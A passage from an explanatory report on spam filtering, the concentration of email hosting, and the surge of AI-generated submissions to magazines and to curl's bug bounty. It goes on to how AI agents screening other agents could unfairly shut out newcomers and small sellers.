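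Some compliance work protects nobody. Berezin found 458,467 popular domains with a DMARC record, where a domain's owner publishes how recipients should handle forged mail. About a fifth of the owners use the same minimal record, with which they request no action against forgeries and no reports about them. He thinks they copied it to satisfy a checklist, since it meets the bulk-sender rules.

Other defences inconvenience legitimate senders very little. In greylisting, a server first rejects a message with a temporary error. Proper mail servers try again a few minutes later, but many spam programs don't. Holzbauer and colleagues found that greylisting roughly halved spam and affected regular mail only by delaying it. They also found that accepting only encrypted connections over IPv6, the newer version of internet addressing, would stop even more spam but reject much of the legitimate mail.

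### Where the mail went

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) measured how many organisations had outsourced their email. Among 93,538 consistently popular domains, the share that ran their own mail servers fell from 11.7% in 2017 to 7.9% in 2021, while the five largest companies' combined share rose from 40.1% to 49.0%. Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%.

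Berezin's newer figures show the same trend among the million most popular domains. In 2016, 44.6% of those that accepted mail ran their own server, and by July 2026 only 22.4% did. These shares are much higher than those of Liu and colleagues, probably because the methods differ. Berezin relies on the mail server name that a domain lists publicly, but a company that uses Google's server can list it under the company's own name. Liu and colleagues also connected to the servers and checked how they identified themselves. In a sample of 200 ordinary .com domains that listed unusual server names, going by the names alone gave the right provider only 40% of the time.

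The degree of concentration depends on which domains one counts. W3Techs (2025) covers websites of all sizes, and DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30 million domains, including those of many small businesses that got email with their web hosting.

| Source | Domains | Google | Microsoft | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 93,538 popular domains | 28.5% | 10.8% | 39.3% |
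| W3Techs, 2025 | 1,000 most popular websites | 33.2% | 12.2% | 45.4% |
| W3Techs, 2025 | all websites | 16.7% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Berezin, 2026 | top million with email | 21.8% | 16.8% | 38.6% |
| DNS Archive, 2026 | 30 million domains | 12.0% | 9.6% | 21.6% |

All these studies count domains, not people. Gmail.com is a single domain with over a billion users, so the two companies handle a larger share of personal email than the table suggests.

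Local companies still lead in parts of Europe. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025) studied five countries' domains and found a local company in first place in each. But the five largest providers' combined share was growing in all of them, and in 2025 it ranged from 29.1% in Slovakia to 70.1% in Estonia.

### Did spam defence cause the concentration?

Spam gave organisations two reasons to stop running their own mail servers. Large providers filter incoming mail better because they see more of it, and their customers' outgoing mail is less likely to be lost to spam filters. Liu and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the popular domains that gave up their own servers moved to Google or Microsoft. They also found more domains using companies such as Proofpoint and Mimecast, which filter mail before passing it to the customer's server. This growth is the clearest sign that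 organisations were paying for protection. But organisations can buy this filtering and keep their own servers, so trouble with outgoing mail may have been the stronger reason to give them up.

Other internet services became concentrated in a few companies without a spam problem. Seijsener cites Zembruzki and colleagues, who found that five US companies hosted over 30% of the domains they studied. Running any kind of server takes work, and Google and Microsoft sell email together with calendars, file storage and office software. Many organisations would probably have switched to them even if spam had never existed.

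The stricter rules for bulk senders can't have started the trend either, since they took effect in 2024 and self-hosting was already declining in 2017. Spam defence was probably one of several causes, but no study has measured how much it contributed. A survey asking organisations why they switched would help to estimate this.

Whatever the cause, a few companies' mistakes now matter much more. If Google wrongly blocks a small firm, that firm can no longer email more than a fifth of popular domains or anyone who uses Gmail. The firm can't choose another company to handle that mail, because its customers chose Google.

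### What a flood does to a filter

Legitimate senders can also lose out when unwanted traffic grows, even if the filter stays the same. Suppose a company receives 10,000 approaches, such as job applications or sales offers, and 80% are unwanted. Its filter catches 99% of the unwanted ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the good ones. That lets in 80 unwanted approaches and 1,990 good ones, so about 4% of what gets through is unwanted.

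If the unwanted share rises to 98%, the next 10,000 approaches include 9,800 unwanted ones and 200 good ones. The same filter lets in 98 of the unwanted ones and 199 of the good ones, so 33% of what gets through is unwanted. To get back to 4%, the company can let in only eight of the 9,800, a catch rate of about 99.92%.

If the company can't get a better filter, it has to lower the threshold for blocking, which also blocks more good approaches. How many more depends on how the scores overlap. If the scores for good and unwanted approaches both follow bell curves of the same width, the false positive rate rises from 0.5% to about 4%:

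| Unwanted share of approaches | Catch rate | Good approaches blocked | Unwanted share of what arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 98% | 99% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 98% | 99.92% | 4% | 4% |

An honest applicant is then eight times as likely to be turned away, although neither the applicant nor the application has changed. The best email filters catch more than 99.92% of spam and block almost no good mail, but their developers have had decades of practice and enormous numbers of examples, which a magazine or a small software project doesn't have.

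### When an open channel closes

*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (February 2026), by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes magazines, courts, newspapers, legislators and employers in this position. They had relied on the effort of writing to limit how much they received, and language models have removed almost all of that effort. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. Many people had apparently pasted its guidelines into an AI and sent in the result. The magazine later reopened with a way to tell human stories from AI-written ones that it considers adequate, but Schneier and Sanders write that no one knows how long it will work.

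Schneier and Sanders don't think institutions should simply try to keep AI out. Well-funded scientists could always hire someone to improve their English, and now every scientist can get that help from AI. AI can also help job seekers write better cover letters and citizens write to their representatives. Schneier and Sanders distinguish these uses from fraud by who gains power rather than by the technology, and they object to fraud, such as a lobbyist sending many letters in the names of different citizens.

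This distinction is sensible, but a filter that reads only the text can't apply it, because a citizen's AI-assisted letter and a lobbyist's fake one may be identical. To tell them apart, a legislator's office would have to check who sent each letter, which would make writing harder for the citizen too. Schneier and Sanders also expect that outlets wanting only human writing will have to limit submissions to authors they trust. That would protect established writers, but someone who has never published a story would have no way to earn that trust.

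The right policy can change quickly, as it did for curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened in a series of blog posts that includes *The pressure* (2026). From 2019, the project paid people who found security flaws, with over $100,000 going to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In most years more than 15% of reports were genuine, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%, largely because of fabricated, AI-generated reports. Volunteers and staff had to investigate over 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from six or seven.

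Stenberg ended the payments on January 31, 2026, but curl still accepted reports. He rejected charging people to submit a report, because international payments and refunds are a burden and a fee would deter some people with genuine findings. He also wanted to know how reporters had behaved towards other projects, the kind of shared reputation that email providers built.

The number of reports fell at first, then rose to about twice the 2025 level, but the later reports were much better. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of genuine reports returned to around 15% or 16%. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from recent months. Ending the payments may have put off people only after money, but better AI models probably helped too, and the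 two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

A rule against AI-assisted reports to curl would have blocked mostly junk in 2025, but a year later it would have blocked every real vulnerability that people reported. Spam filters also had to adjust as the signs of spam changed, but AI assistance went from a sign of a bad report to nearly the opposite. The project's problem now is that good reports take longer to deal with than bad ones. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them and worried about his colleagues' health. A filter can't reduce this work, because curl wants these reports.

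### Whose agents would be shut out

When a company's agent screens other agents, it will probably favour those from well-known providers. This is often reasonable, but a new agent company, like a new mail server, has no track record. If large shops admit only agents from Meta, Google and OpenAI, customers have little reason to try a newcomer's agent, so the newcomer has no chance to build one.

Requiring a track record also puts small sellers at a disadvantage. Suppose a shopper's agent trusts a shop only after 20 successful deals with users of the same kind of agent. A large retailer reaches 20 within minutes of opening, but a furniture maker who sells two tables a month needs ten months. During that time, shoppers' agents may not show their users the furniture maker's offers.

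In the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, weaker models were much easier to trick into paying a dishonest business. Shops therefore have reason to be wary of cheap or old agents, which attackers are more likely to have hijacked. If shops turn these agents away, their users, who may already get worse deals, would also have fewer shops to choose from. The same applies to someone who runs an agent on a laptop for privacy and shares an internet address with strangers.

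Being wrongly refused by one shop is a nuisance, but it becomes serious if every shop uses the same screening service. Suppose ten shops each wrongly refuse 0.5% of honest agents. If their errors are independent, almost no agent is refused by all ten. If they share a service, the same 0.5% are refused everywhere, which would affect 50,000 people among ten million users.

Researchers have started to measure concentration in the services that agents use. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) looks at servers that give agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such access. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly. This index can understate the power to exclude. By Berezin's figures, Google and Microsoft add only about 0.08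 (0.218² + 0.168²) to the index for email, but a sender whom both companies block can't reach 39% of popular domains.

### Could agents be fairer than filters?

Screening by agents also has some advantages over email filters. A filter often discards a message without telling anyone, and may do so because of what a neighbour on the sender's network did. An agent can read the request itself and ask for whatever is missing. It could also offer something between acceptance and refusal, such as a small first order. An honest stranger with an unfamiliar provider might do better with such an agent than a small mail server does with Hotmail.

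Appeals could also be much cheaper to review. At the token prices assumed earlier, an agent that reads 10,000 tokens of evidence and writes 1,000 costs 1.5 cents, while five minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour costs $2.50. A provider that can't afford to have people review every complaint from a small sender could afford to have an agent do it.

But spammers can appeal as well. In the flood example, the stricter filter blocks about 9,792 unwanted approaches and eight good ones. If all of them appeal, and the agent that hears the appeals admits every good one and only 0.1% of the unwanted ones, about ten more unwanted approaches get in, and their share of what arrives doubles to about 8%. The appeals also cost $147, or about $18 for each good approach rescued. If appealing requires a small deposit, and only 1% of the unwanted senders appeal, the agent hears about 100 appeals and almost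 never admits an unwanted one.

Attackers can also learn from explanations, as spammers did from their test accounts. A persuasive appeal could fool the agent, as absurd stories sometimes fooled the sellers in the coffee-bean experiment. It would therefore be safer to decide appeals on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a signed mandate or a record of completed deals, though newcomers have less of it. Two screening agents that each demand proof before giving any could get stuck, as two challenge-response systems can.

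A company that wants to know how many honest agents it turns away could admit a small random sample of the agents it would normally refuse, give them a low spending limit, and watch how they behave. Hotmail learned about its own mistakes similarly, by asking volunteers to label random messages. The test costs little, but only a company that cares about wrongly refusing agents will run it. An appeal can correct a mistake, but it won't help a customer whose agent a company has blocked on purpose, as Amazon has blocked Muse.
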